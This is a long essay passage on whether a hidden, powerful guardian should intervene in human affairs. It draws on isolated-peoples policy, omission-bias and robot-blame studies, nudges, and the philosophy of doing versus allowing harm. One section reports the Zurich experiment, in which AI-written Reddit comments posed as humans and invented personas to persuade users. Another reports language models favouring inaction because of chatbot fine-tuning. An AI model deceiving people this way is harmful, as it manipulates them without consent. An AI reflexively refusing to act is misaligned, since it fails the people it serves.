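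*Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados* (Oliveira, 2026) describes how Funai now monitors isolated groups. Funai has 115 records of such groups, with 29 confirmed and 86 still under investigation. Its staff study satellite images and make periodic expeditions to look for traces of people without meeting them. They also run health checkpoints to control access to the land and keep contingency plans in case a group approaches. Funai gives isolated groups no aid, and it has trouble saying how many people it protects.

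Nearly all of this effort goes into controlling outsiders. In June and July 2026, Funai agents spent 60 days marking the borders of a 411,000-hectare territory for the Kawahiva people, according to Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026). Oliveira also cites a study that lists 86 areas with records of isolated groups, eight of which have no legal protection. If Funai did nothing, loggers and miners would move into these areas. A guardian on the Brazilian model would therefore leave humans alone but spend much of its time keeping other powers away from the Earth, a larger job than Ball's few discreet scientists would take on.

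### North Sentinel Island

The Sentinelese live on a small forested island that belongs to India. Outlook Business' *American Arrested for Trespassing on North Sentinel Island* recounts that a British expedition took several of them to Port Blair in 1880, where they fell ill and some died. According to The Independent, the islanders shot a hail of arrows at Indian anthropologists who came in 1970 and 1973. In 1974 the anthropologists left coconuts, pots and a live pig on the beach. They kept bringing gifts, and in January 1991 a group of 28 islanders came to meet them for the first time.

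India stopped the gifts in 1996, five years after they had begun to work. Malay Mail (2017) reports that activists had come to see such missions as cultural destruction, and that India was following the example of several South American governments. The Jarawa, another people of the same archipelago, are an example of what the activists feared. After contact they began to fish and weave baskets for money, and sometimes snatched food from market stalls. Tourists filmed themselves throwing food to Jarawa at the roadside and ordering the women to dance.

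An Indian minister told parliament in 2019 that the policy toward the Sentinelese was "eyes-on and hands-off", according to NDTV's *1 Confrontational Incident Reported With Sentinelese In 10 Years* (2019). The reserve extends five kilometers out to sea, and ships and aircraft patrol it. The minister counted one violent or hostile incident in ten years with the Sentinelese, whose population he put at 50, and 19 with the Jarawa, whose population he put at 514. These figures aren't clear evidence that isolation succeeded, because the Jarawa had less than twice as many incidents per person and a single Sentinelese incident is too few to support a comparison.

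The figure of 50 is a guess. National Geographic gives the population as no more than a few hundred. Officials preparing the 2027 census have considered counting the islanders by their body heat, according to The Week's *Census in Andaman Tribal Affairs Ministry may go for 'non-invasive thermal census'* (2025). A government that doesn't know whether it is protecting 50 people or 200 could easily miss an epidemic that killed a third of them. The record of non-contact is therefore lopsided, because outsiders are usually present to count the deaths that follow contact, while deaths in isolation mostly go uncounted.

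Outsiders also get through. In 2018 the American missionary John Allen Chau reached the island in a dinghy with the help of five fishermen, and the islanders killed him. Police charged seven people with helping him, according to a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2018), the upper house of India's parliament. Another American landed in 2025, and police arrested him. Trawlers and poachers are a more regular problem. They often enter the coastal buffer zones of the archipelago's reserves and take the sharks, lobsters and turtles that island peoples live on, according to a researcher in Mongabay's *India's isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026). Even with a coast guard, India has trouble enforcing its rule, as a galactic club would.

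### How many people die after contact

Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied census records of 238 contacted societies in Brazil. For 22 of these societies, they found population estimates dating from an average of 45 years before sustained peaceful contact. These earlier populations were on average 5.5 times larger than populations at the time of contact. Another set of 24 groups, with counts both at contact and in the next 20 years, fell by a further 43 percent on average after contact. A people of 1,000 that followed both averages would have had about 180 members when peaceful contact began and about 100 at its lowest point.

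Most of that loss comes before what officials would record as first contact. Germs, slave raids and gunfire can all reach a people long before anyone formally meets them, so keeping officials away isn't enough to protect them.

The survivors then recovered quickly. Most groups were growing again within ten years, many by about 4 percent a year, though some of the increase came from immigrants and mergers with other groups. At that rate, the 100 survivors in the example would need almost 60 years to become 1,000 again. Hamilton and his coauthors also simulated what happens to groups of different sizes in the century after contact. A group of two almost always died out, and a group of more than 500 almost never did. Better medical care made the most difference to groups of about 10 to 20 people.

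These encouraging growth rates cover only the societies that were lucky or large enough to survive contact, because those that died out left no population to count. The same paper estimates that about 75 percent of Brazil's known societies became extinct after Europeans arrived.

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) collects accounts of 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three-quarters of them. The average epidemic killed about a quarter of the population within a year, and the worst killed 97 percent. Small isolated groups suffer so badly because a disease like measles infects nearly everyone, then disappears for lack of people to infect. By the time it returns, the people who became immune may have died of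 old age.

Epidemics became less deadly over time. The paper's statistical model gives a death rate of 24 percent for a contact in 1963 and predicts 10 percent for one in 2015. Each epidemic after 2000 killed fewer than 5 percent, but there were only four, and two were hepatitis, which seldom kills. Hill, who was present soon after several first contacts, thinks the outcome depends mostly on whether anyone stays to nurse the sick.

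| People contacted | Care they received | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A band of Northern Ache, Paraguay, 1978 | Antibiotics and food from missionaries and anthropologists | 1 of 25 |
| Puerto Barra Ache, Paraguay, 1979 | A missionary family that never left | 0 of 35 |
| An Ache community, Paraguay, 1975 | Missionaries who took a vacation after a year | "Many" |
| Yora, or Nahua, Peru, 1980s | Missionaries who took a furlough after up to six months | Dozens within a few weeks |

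Four cases from one participant's experience can't establish a death rate, and the two good ones involve only 60 people. But germs alone don't easily explain the Nahua deaths, since the same people had been surviving similar infections while someone was looking after them. Brazil's early record also suggests that care mattered. *A «halfway» policy*, a study of how Brazil treats recently contacted peoples, reports that the government made health measures part of its work after contact only after it changed its policy in 1987. The deaths that persuaded Possuelo's generation to stop making contact were therefore due, to an unknown extent, to contact without adequate medicine.

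### The argument for planned contact

Walker and Hill's *Protecting isolated tribes*, a June 2015 editorial in *Science*, argued that governments should plan contact with isolated peoples instead of waiting for it to happen by accident. ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* reports that they considered it unethical to leave these peoples alone under present conditions. According to a critical summary in Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, they doubted that isolated populations could last genetically, immunologically or politically, and they expected people to welcome contact once they knew that nobody would enslave or massacre them.

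Whether planned contact would save lives depends on two probabilities that nobody knows: how likely a group is to meet outsiders by accident anyway, and how likely a medical team is to leave too early. Suppose that contact kills 25 percent of a group without steady care and 2 percent with it. If a is the chance of accidental contact and r is the chance that a planned team leaves early, then the expected death rates are

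left alone: 25a percent

planned contact: 25r + 2(1 − r) percent

If teams never leave early, planned contact is safer whenever the chance of an accident is above 8 percent. That threshold rises to 31 percent if one team in four leaves early, and to 54 percent if half do. Walker and Hill think accidents are very likely, while their opponents doubt that the teams would stay as long as they should.

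In *Isolated tribes*, a letter to *Science*, Feather (2015) called it implausible that such a contact would go to plan without anyone dying. He expected oil companies and loggers to take advantage of any policy that encouraged contact. He wrote that Peru, whose official policy was to leave isolated peoples alone, had already opened roughly a third of the Nahua's protected area to gas extraction. Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* objected that the editorial's own examples of safe contact had been catastrophic. In *Scientists Must Let World's Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions*, the journalist David Hill (2015) argued that planned contact would violate people's rights as well as endanger them.

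Indigenous organizations had a direct interest because their members are often the isolated peoples' nearest neighbors. In a letter printed beside Feather's, the anthropologist John Bodley pointed out that AIDESEP, which represents Indigenous peoples of the Peruvian Amazon, supports protection without contact. Bodley thought nobody knew whether isolated tribes or the commercial world could survive in the long term. Brazil's government hasn't taken up the editorial's proposal either, and its Ministry of Indigenous Peoples restated in November 2026 that it does not encourage contact.

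The two sides disagree less about practice than their language suggests. Feather approvingly quoted Walker and Hill's warning that these tribes have little chance unless governments protect them far better. He also wanted emergency doctors ready in case a group made contact itself. *The decade of contact* (2017), a post on Ethnoground, a blog about Amazonian peoples, calls the choice between forced contact and leaving people alone a false one. The two sides still disagree about who should initiate contact. Feather argued that only the tribes themselves may decide, which gives them the right that Mill denied to the peoples he called barbarous.

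Márcio Santilli, a former president of Funai, gave a more modest defense of isolation in Scientific American years before the editorial. He accepted that protection only delays contact, but thought the delay was central to reducing the damage. The epidemic figures support him. A group first contacted in 2015 instead of 1963 would have faced less than half the predicted death rate.

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries. It finds that logging threatens nearly 65 percent of them, mining about 40 percent and agribusiness around 20 percent. CBS News' *Half of uncontacted Indigenous tribes "could be wiped out" in 10 years* gives the same figures. Extractive industries of all kinds, including oil and gas, threaten 90 percent, according to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous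 peoples* (2025). These figures come from a campaign that opposes contact and wants governments to act. The count also depends on the standard of proof, since Brazil has 115 records but only 29 confirmed groups. The warning that half of the groups could be wiped out within ten years is a forecast.

### Observers who stepped in

People who study or film wild animals usually follow a rule against helping them. Jane Goodall's *In the Shadow of Man* (1971) describes a 1966 polio outbreak among the chimpanzees she studied at Gombe in Tanzania. People living nearby had caught the disease first. Several chimpanzees died and others lost the use of their limbs. Goodall's team obtained oral vaccine and fed it to the chimpanzees in bananas.

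In 2018 the BBC series *Dynasties* showed emperor penguins stuck in a steep icy gully in Antarctica, some with chicks on their feet. The film crew cut a shallow ramp into the ice and walked away, and many of the birds climbed out.

In both cases the usual reasons for the rule did not apply. Saving a gazelle deprives a lion of a meal, but no other animal needed those penguins to die in the gully. At Gombe, humans had probably brought the disease, and the researchers had been altering the chimpanzees' lives for years by feeding them bananas. The ramp resembles the sample that the guardian left for the virologist, because it helped only those who used it. The vaccine was closer to killing the infected bat. Although the chimpanzees could see Goodall, they did not know what she had done for them and had no way to decline it.

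### Being able to refuse

Human experience supports the zoo hypothesis in one respect, since a strong society can have good reasons to stay away from a weak one. The best-documented reason is infection, which may not apply to a guardian. A machine or a distant civilization could announce itself by radio without spreading the germs that killed the Nahua. The Jarawa's troubles are a better warning, since they came partly from living beside a richer society. But much of that harm came from tourists and settlers, whom a single well-meaning guardian would not bring.

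A larger difference is that isolated peoples usually know about the outsiders. Survival International describes them as aware of the outside world and opposed to contact. Glenn Shepard, an anthropologist whom Oliveira interviewed, traces the isolation of some Amazonian groups to 1895 to 1912, when rubber barons enslaved and killed their ancestors and the survivors fled. Some groups still trade or communicate at a distance with settled neighbors. The Sentinelese know that people come in boats, and they have told them to leave. In the terms used earlier, Brazil and India practice something close to open abstaining.

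Isolated peoples can also choose to make contact. On November 16, 2026, about 20 isolated Awá, including children, approached a government post in the Brazilian state of Maranhão. They apparently asked for yams and carried them back into the forest, according to ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026). Nobody knows why they came. Observador's *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (2026) raises the possibility that it was a call for help, since loggers and hunters have been invading their forest. The ministry sent health workers and cautioned that a brief visit doesn't mean a people has given up its isolation. The Awá chose when and where to make contact and how long to stay, but humanity couldn't do the same with a hidden guardian because nobody would know where to find it.

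One part of the human practice does resemble concealed observation. Smithsonian Magazine's *Protecting the World's Last Isolated Communities From Above* describes how Walker, the anthropologist who also argued for planned contact, buys commercial satellite images of 29 isolated villages to count the huts and measure the gardens. The villagers can shoot at a boat, but they can hardly object to a satellite when they have no way of knowing its purpose. Walker couldn't ask their permission without making the contact that satellite monitoring is meant to avoid.

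## Experiments on blame for inaction and on hidden influence

If people discovered a concealed guardian, they might blame it for the disasters it had let happen, or resent what it had secretly done to them. Psychologists have tested both kinds of judgment, but with parents, repairmen and robots instead of guardians.

### Omission bias

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting more harshly than equal or greater harm that follows from doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 20 people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might itself kill some children. Each subject marked the highest rate of vaccine deaths at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate up to 9 in 10,000. The average answer was about 5.5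 in 10,000, and it was about the same when subjects were asked about supporting a law requiring the vaccine.

That average probably exaggerates the bias. The scale stopped at 10, so careless answers could only pull the average down, and people choosing at random would have averaged 5. Another version of the question, which avoids this problem, described a vaccine that had no side effects but sometimes failed, so some vaccinated children still died of flu. Subjects accepted an average of 7.1 deaths in this version, although the outcome for a child who died was the same.

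Ritov and Baron write that most of their subjects showed no bias. If so, the average of 5.5 means the others would accept hardly any vaccine deaths. Connolly and Reb dispute the usual reading of such studies in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, and their subtitle questions both the omission and the bias.

Other experiments ask people to judge someone else's conduct. In a scenario by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, a tennis player named John knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in the other he says nothing while his opponent orders it. Ten of 33 subjects thought John behaved worse when he recommended it, and nobody thought silence was worse. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the test with a separate group for each ending. The group that read about the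 recommendation rated John's conduct as more immoral than the other group did, by a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread). They also thought he had more clearly caused and intended the harm.

In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), Yeung, Yay and Feldman pooled 49 results comparing action with inaction, drawn from 21 samples. The average difference was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. With a difference of 0.45, a randomly chosen person judging a harmful act will be harsher than one judging a harmful omission about 62 percent of the time. The difference was larger for blame than for people's own decisions. There were some signs that researchers had left weaker results unpublished, so the true figure may be lower.

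Ritov and Baron think people have good reason to excuse most omissions, because someone who fails to help often doesn't know that help is needed. A guardian that foresees an epidemic can't plead ignorance, but knowledge alone does not remove the bias toward inaction. The parents in the vaccine study knew the exact risks, and many still preferred to do nothing.

### Blaming a robot for standing by

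People may hold robots to a different standard than humans. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments in which 316 participants considered a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it onto a track where it would kill one. Participants blamed a human repairman more for diverting the train than for letting it run, but blamed a repair robot more for letting it run.

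Malle and Scheutz report three further experiments in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*. This table shows how much more participants blamed intervening than doing nothing, on a sliding scale from no blame to the most possible. A negative number means they blamed inaction more.

| Experiment | Participants in the experiment | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with drawings of a mechanical robot | 633 | 20.1 | −7.4 |
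| Second, with similar drawings | 941 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Third, text only | 423 | 30.7 | 0 |
| Third, with a drawing of a mechanical robot | 423 | 17.7 | −5.1 |

The largest experiment did not replicate the reversal. The experiment with 633 participants found it, but only with neutral wording. When participants read about directing the train "toward the single miner", the difference between human and robot disappeared.

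The results with 423 participants are also weaker than they look. For the text-only comparison, the paper reports a 0.031 probability of getting such a large difference by chance, which matches a test that counts differences in only one direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.06, and the comparison with drawings gives 0.08, so neither meets the customary threshold of 0.05. People seem to excuse a robot more readily than a human for sacrificing one person to save four, but there is little evidence that they reliably blame a robot more than a human for standing by.

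Malle and Scheutz also described a stationary AI that watched the mine through surveillance cameras, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to a hidden guardian. Participants judged it much as they judged the human, blaming it more for acting than for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people had no clear idea of what an AI is and applied the expectations they would have of anyone. People who now use AI every day might answer differently.

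People do not always want a robot to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, who judged a robot more favorably for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving two people who were to blame for the accident.

### What people think an agent's job is

People sometimes blame inaction more than action even when the agent is human. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, used a story about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but endanger a child. According to a summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, participants blamed a human pilot far more for canceling the strike than for launching it, but blamed machines about equally for either decision. A pilot's job is to carry out missions, so canceling one may look like a failure of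 duty.

Other findings support this. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, regardless of whether the offender was a human or a machine. Ritov and Baron mention earlier experiments in which decision makers responsible for others preferred harmful actions to harmful omissions.

How people judge a guardian may therefore depend more on the duties they think it has than on what it is made of. If they discovered a hidden watcher that had promised them nothing, they might judge it as they would a passerby. If it told them it had been their protector, they would probably judge it more like a doctor who had watched a patient die without trying to help.

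The guardian's power makes any such prediction uncertain. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judge machines more like humans when they see more agency in them, which suggests that they would excuse a guardian's inaction as they would a person's. But the repairman and the robot could save four miners only by killing a fifth, while the guardian in the market town could prevent ten million deaths by killing a bat. None of these experiments measured how much people blame someone who could have saved everyone without sacrificing anything, and people would presumably blame them much more.

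Ritov and Baron consider omission bias a mistake. If someone has to either kill five people or let ten die, and chance decides who the victims are, everyone has a lower risk of dying if that person kills the five. Many philosophers would disagree that the bias is a mistake, and testing more people would not settle the question.

### Language models that prefer to do nothing

Some AI systems favor inaction more strongly than people do. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 Americans. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall result, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than the people. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting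 would break a moral rule.

The models were also biased toward answering "no". 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it. A researcher who asked only about leaving would mistake some of this bias for a preference for inaction.

Asking both ways separates a bias toward answering "no" from a bias toward inaction. Suppose a model says "no" to leaving in 80 percent of cases and "no" to staying in 60 percent. It then chooses inaction 80 percent of the time under the first wording and 40 percent under the second. The average is 60 percent, so the model does prefer doing nothing, but less strongly than it appears to under the first wording. Cheung and colleagues found both biases when they reworded the dilemmas in a study with 474 human participants,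 and again in one with 491 participants that used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

They then looked for the cause by comparing versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the version without that training did not, and neither did one that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. A machine guardian that let an epidemic spread might therefore be following a habit from its training, even if it sincerely described its inaction as respect for human independence.

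Such tests are fragile. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) showed that models can change their moral judgments when a researcher relabels "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Cheung and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by varying the wording, but the models they tested (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) are now old. Newer models could have more or less of the bias, since it seems to depend on how developers fine-tune them.

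### Whether a nudge has to be hidden

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing options or changing their cost much. A common example is a default, the option people get if they do nothing. If defaults worked only on people who didn't notice them, a guardian that wanted to influence human choices would have a practical reason to hide.

Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues tested whether a default still works when people are told about it in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). They gave laboratory participants money and let them donate part of it to reduce carbon emissions. Some participants saw a donation already filled in. Others saw the same default with a notice that it might influence them, a notice of its purpose, or both. The default raised donations, and none of the notices significantly weakened it. The experiment could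 have missed a small loss of influence, but the default clearly didn't depend on secrecy.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues found much the same with a weightier choice in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015). Their participants filled in a hypothetical document about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to speak. The researchers told some participants about the default beforehand. They told others afterward and let them revise their answers. The default influenced both groups.

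These results weaken the case for secrecy, although telling people about a default reveals much less than telling them that a guardian exists. The virologist in the market town would presumably use the misfiled sample just as eagerly if she knew who had left it, but she could no longer think of the vaccine as entirely her own achievement.

An argument's persuasiveness may depend on who people think is making it. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read moral justifications written by humans and by AI, and often couldn't tell which was which. They agreed more with the ones they believed were human, regardless of who had written them. A guardian that argued openly might therefore persuade fewer people than one that passed for human.

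### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried hidden persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion, invite counterarguments, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Over several months ending in early 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there from accounts posing as ordinary users, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The AI invented experiences to suit its arguments, writing variously as a rape survivor, a trauma counselor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

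Some replies used only the text of the post. For others, a second AI first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts, so that the reply could be tailored to that person. A third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers reported that the tailored replies earned deltas about 18 percent of the time and the untailored ones 17 percent, so profiling users made almost no difference. The trained model's replies earned deltas 9 percent of the time, and human commenters earned them about 3 percent of the time.

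The comparison with humans is rough, because human commenters choose which posts to answer and many write only a line or two. The experiment also had no accounts openly labeled as AI, so it can't show how much the disguise helped. According to the draft, no user said they suspected that the comments came from an AI.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after finishing it, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. Many users were furious. Someone persuaded by a sound argument could still accept its conclusion after learning who wrote it, but anyone moved by the survivor's story had relied on events that never happened. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The researchers replied that the test had required people to be unaware of it, and that society needed to know how persuasive such systems could be. A hidden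 guardian could likewise argue that its work requires people to be unaware of it.

The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but the university at first declined to block the paper because it judged the risks small and the findings important. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experimenting on them.

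## Whether letting harm happen differs from causing it for a far more powerful being

People tend to excuse harm that follows from doing nothing, and many philosophers think they are partly right. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If the doctrine applies to a guardian, letting the virus kill ten million people would be easier to justify than releasing it.

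### Two rescues

The British philosopher Philippa Foot compared two rescues in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). In both, you are driving to save five people from a rising tide. In the first, you hear that a man somewhere else also needs rescuing, but the five would die if you stopped for him. In the second, a man lies trapped on the narrow road, and you can reach the five only by driving over him. The choice in both cases is between one death and five, yet most people think you may leave the first man to die but may not run over the second.

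Foot explained the difference in terms of rights. People have a right not to be interfered with, and sometimes also a right to be helped. Interfering with someone usually requires more justification than withholding help. Foot had already used a similar pair of medical cases in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). A doctor may refuse one patient a large dose of a scarce drug to divide it among five others, but may not kill a patient to make a serum from his body.

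The American philosopher Warren Quinn tried to explain why the right against interference should be stronger than the right to aid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that if others could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. He held that you have a real say over your body only if that say can override the greater needs of others.

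Quinn also answered the bathtub case, in which letting the boy drown seems as bad as drowning him. The police need less justification to enter your home than an ordinary citizen does, but when they break in without justification, they act at least as badly as a burglar. In the same way, allowing a death may need less justification than causing one, but an unjustified allowing can be as bad as an unjustified killing. So even if a guardian only allowed the ten million deaths, it still needs a good enough reason for allowing them.

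### Where the line falls

Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the agent's part in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. You do harm if you start the sequence, or keep it going when it would have stopped. You allow harm if you fail to stop the sequence, or if you remove an obstacle that would have stopped it.

In *Morality and Consequences* (1980), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to distinguish doing harm from allowing it without relying on any moral judgment. He considered all the ways a person could have moved at the time. If only a few of them would have led to the harm, the person's role is positive, which is close to doing. If nearly all of them would have, the role is negative, which is close to allowing. Suppose a vehicle is rolling toward a cliff. John's role is positive if he kicks away a rock that would have stopped it, because few of his possible movements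 would have dislodged the rock. His role is negative if he fails to push a rock into its path, because almost anything else he did would have had the same result.

Bennett concluded that the distinction between causing harm and letting it happen has no moral importance. Nobody deserves less blame for a disaster just because most of the other things they could have done would also have led to it.

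Bennett's test gives a strange result when someone causes a disaster by keeping still. In his example, Henry is in a sealed room full of metallic dust. If he stays motionless, the dust will settle and close an electric circuit, with terrible results, but any movement will keep it in the air. Bennett accepted that Henry's role is positive if he keeps still, while Quinn thought Henry would merely be allowing the harm. The test is also hard to apply to a guardian without a body. Bennett could compare the movements that would lead to the harm with those that would not only because distance and speed can be measured objectively. Nobody has a similar measure for everything a computer program might do, so we can only judge roughly whether most of such a guardian's options would have led to the harm.

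Woollard proposed an account of the difference between doing and allowing harm in *If This Is My Body* (2013) and developed it in a book, *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015). In her example, a boulder is rolling toward Victor, who can't get out of the way, and a parked car would stop it. A snake has bitten Bob, who drives the car away to get to a hospital. On her account, Bob allows Victor's death if the car is Bob's but does harm if it is Victor's, even though his movements are the same.

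Woollard thinks ownership matters because the doctrine protects what belongs to people from both intrusion by others' behavior and demands created by others' needs. Your body is truly yours only if others may not damage it whenever that would be useful or claim the use of it whenever they need it. A rule against doing harm protects you from intrusion, and permission to allow harm protects you from those demands, though neither protection is absolute.

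Shelly Kagan argued that no account of the line between doing and allowing harm could both match ordinary judgments and have moral importance. On one account, you merely allow a harm if it would have happened even if you had never existed. In one of Kagan's cases, a new king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has wasted his inheritance and starves to death. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived. This test therefore implies that the king killed his brother, although he clearly only let him die. We could ask instead whether the harm would have happened if the person had acted differently, but then every failure to prevent a harm would count as doing it. A bystander who let a woman drown would count as killing her, because she would have lived if the bystander had saved her.

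Kagan's challenge works well against Bennett's distinction, which Bennett considered morally unimportant. Woollard's distinction has obvious moral importance, but we can draw it only if we agree on what belongs to whom. A review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), also argues that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm. Since philosophers have not settled on one account, conclusions about a guardian are safest where the accounts agree.

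### The epidemic again

A guardian could play several different parts in the market town's epidemic, and the table applies each test to them.

| What the guardian does | Foot | Bennett | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the virus spread | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Stops killing infected bats one by one, as it used to | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Switches off a machine it built to kill them | Allows | Does | Allows |
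| Ruins the virologist's vaccine | Allows the deaths, but interferes with her | Does | Does |
| Turns back visitors who are bringing a vaccine | Allows the deaths, but interferes with the visitors | Does | Does |

By all three tests, a guardian that only watches lets the harm happen rather than causing it. The virus spread without the guardian's help, it would have kept spreading if the guardian had done almost anything else, and the guardian has not touched anything that belongs to the townspeople.

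Now suppose the guardian has killed every infected bat near the town for 300 years, and then stops. It is withholding its own effort, so it allows the deaths that follow. If a machine had been killing the bats and the guardian switches it off, the guardian causes the deaths by Bennett's test, because only a few of its options involve flipping that switch. By Woollard's test it still allows them, because the machine belongs to the guardian.

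Woollard adds that someone who withdraws help may have to give notice if people have come to rely on it. A concealed guardian can't give notice without revealing that it exists. If the town closed its fever hospital because nobody had needed it for 300 years, more people may die after the guardian stops helping than if it had never helped, and the town will have had no chance to reopen the hospital.

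A guardian that blocks a discovery has a weaker defense. Suppose the virologist develops a vaccine without help, but her method could also produce a weapon, so the guardian ruins her cultures. Woollard counts a third party's property as the victim's if the owner means the victim to use it. The virologist meant the public to have her vaccine, so the guardian has taken away protection that belonged to ten million people.

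By Foot's test, the guardian has merely removed an obstacle to the virus. The philosopher Jeff McMahan described a case that makes this hard to accept. A man jumps from a burning building, a firefighter places a net below him, and the man's enemy pulls it away. Most people would say the enemy killed the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Samuel Rickless defends Foot's classification by suggesting that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. Even if Rickless is right, the virologist can still complain, because she has a right to work without interference.

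The same reasoning applies to a guardian that sabotages every attempt to build its equal. If the engineers meant their machine to cure diseases, and it would have worked, the guardian has harmed everyone who later dies of those diseases.

### Why keeping a quarantine is doing harm

Suppose visitors from another star learn of the epidemic and set out with a vaccine, but the keepers of the zoo turn the visitors' ships back. The keepers are in much the same position as the enemy who pulled away the net, because the ships are not theirs and the visitors meant the townspeople to have the vaccine. The keepers do harm under Bennett's and Woollard's tests, and they interfere with the visitors under Foot's. On any of these views, they are not abstaining, because they have changed what happens on Earth.

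The keepers might reply that they reached the solar system before humans existed and now own it. In that case, they are only refusing to let people cross their property, as Bob refuses to lend his car. But people surely have some claim to the space around their own planet, and they can't dispute the keepers' claim if they don't know about it.

Visitors might instead stay away because they have heard that the guardian is dangerous. In that case the townspeople, like the king's brother, would have survived if the guardian had never existed. But if the guardian did nothing to earn or spread its reputation, it only allowed the deaths.

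The guardian might have launched automatic patrols a million years ago and ignored them since. In an example from Jason Hanna, a woman poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the person about to drink from it. She has to give the warning even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning instead. A guardian that can still call off its patrols has a similar duty to do so, which is stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue.

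Doing harm can sometimes be justified. Keepers who turn back conquerors protect humanity, as Brazil protects isolated peoples by turning back loggers. If the keepers couldn't tell doctors from conquerors, they might save more lives by turning everyone back. But keepers a million years ahead of us could presumably inspect visitors' cargo, and keeping the zoo secret is a poor justification for ten million deaths. The keepers can avoid intervening entirely only if nobody else wants to come, which again assumes that all civilizations have the same motives.

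### What power changes

Bob may leave Victor to die because saving him would kill Bob. Woollard holds that allowing harm is ordinarily permissible when every alternative requires a substantial sacrifice, and that you may have to drive a stranger with a heart attack to the hospital even if this badly damages your car. The guardian in the market town only has to kill one bat, so it can hardly claim that too much is being asked of it.

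A human who met every need that took only a little time or money would soon have neither left, and Woollard thinks we don't have to make such large sacrifices to solve the ongoing problem of poverty. A guardian may never reach that point. Suppose each rescue takes a ten-billionth of its yearly resources. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so preventing all those deaths would take 0.6 percent of its resources. A person who gave that share of their income to charity would not seem especially generous.

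The guardian may also have less claim to protection from other people's demands. Permission to allow harm partly protects an agent's freedom to live its own life, which matters less if the agent has no such life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Frances Kamm points out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, but that reasons based on an agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences.

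Power does not weaken the rule against doing harm in the same way, because that rule protects the victim. Suppose the bat has already bitten a trader on her way to market, and the guardian could stop the epidemic by killing her. Her body belongs to her however powerful the guardian is, so Quinn's argument still counts against killing her. A powerful guardian would seldom face this choice, because it could probably cure her or delay her on the road. Under the doctrine, humans may often allow harm that they may not cause, but a guardian will more often be wrong to do either.

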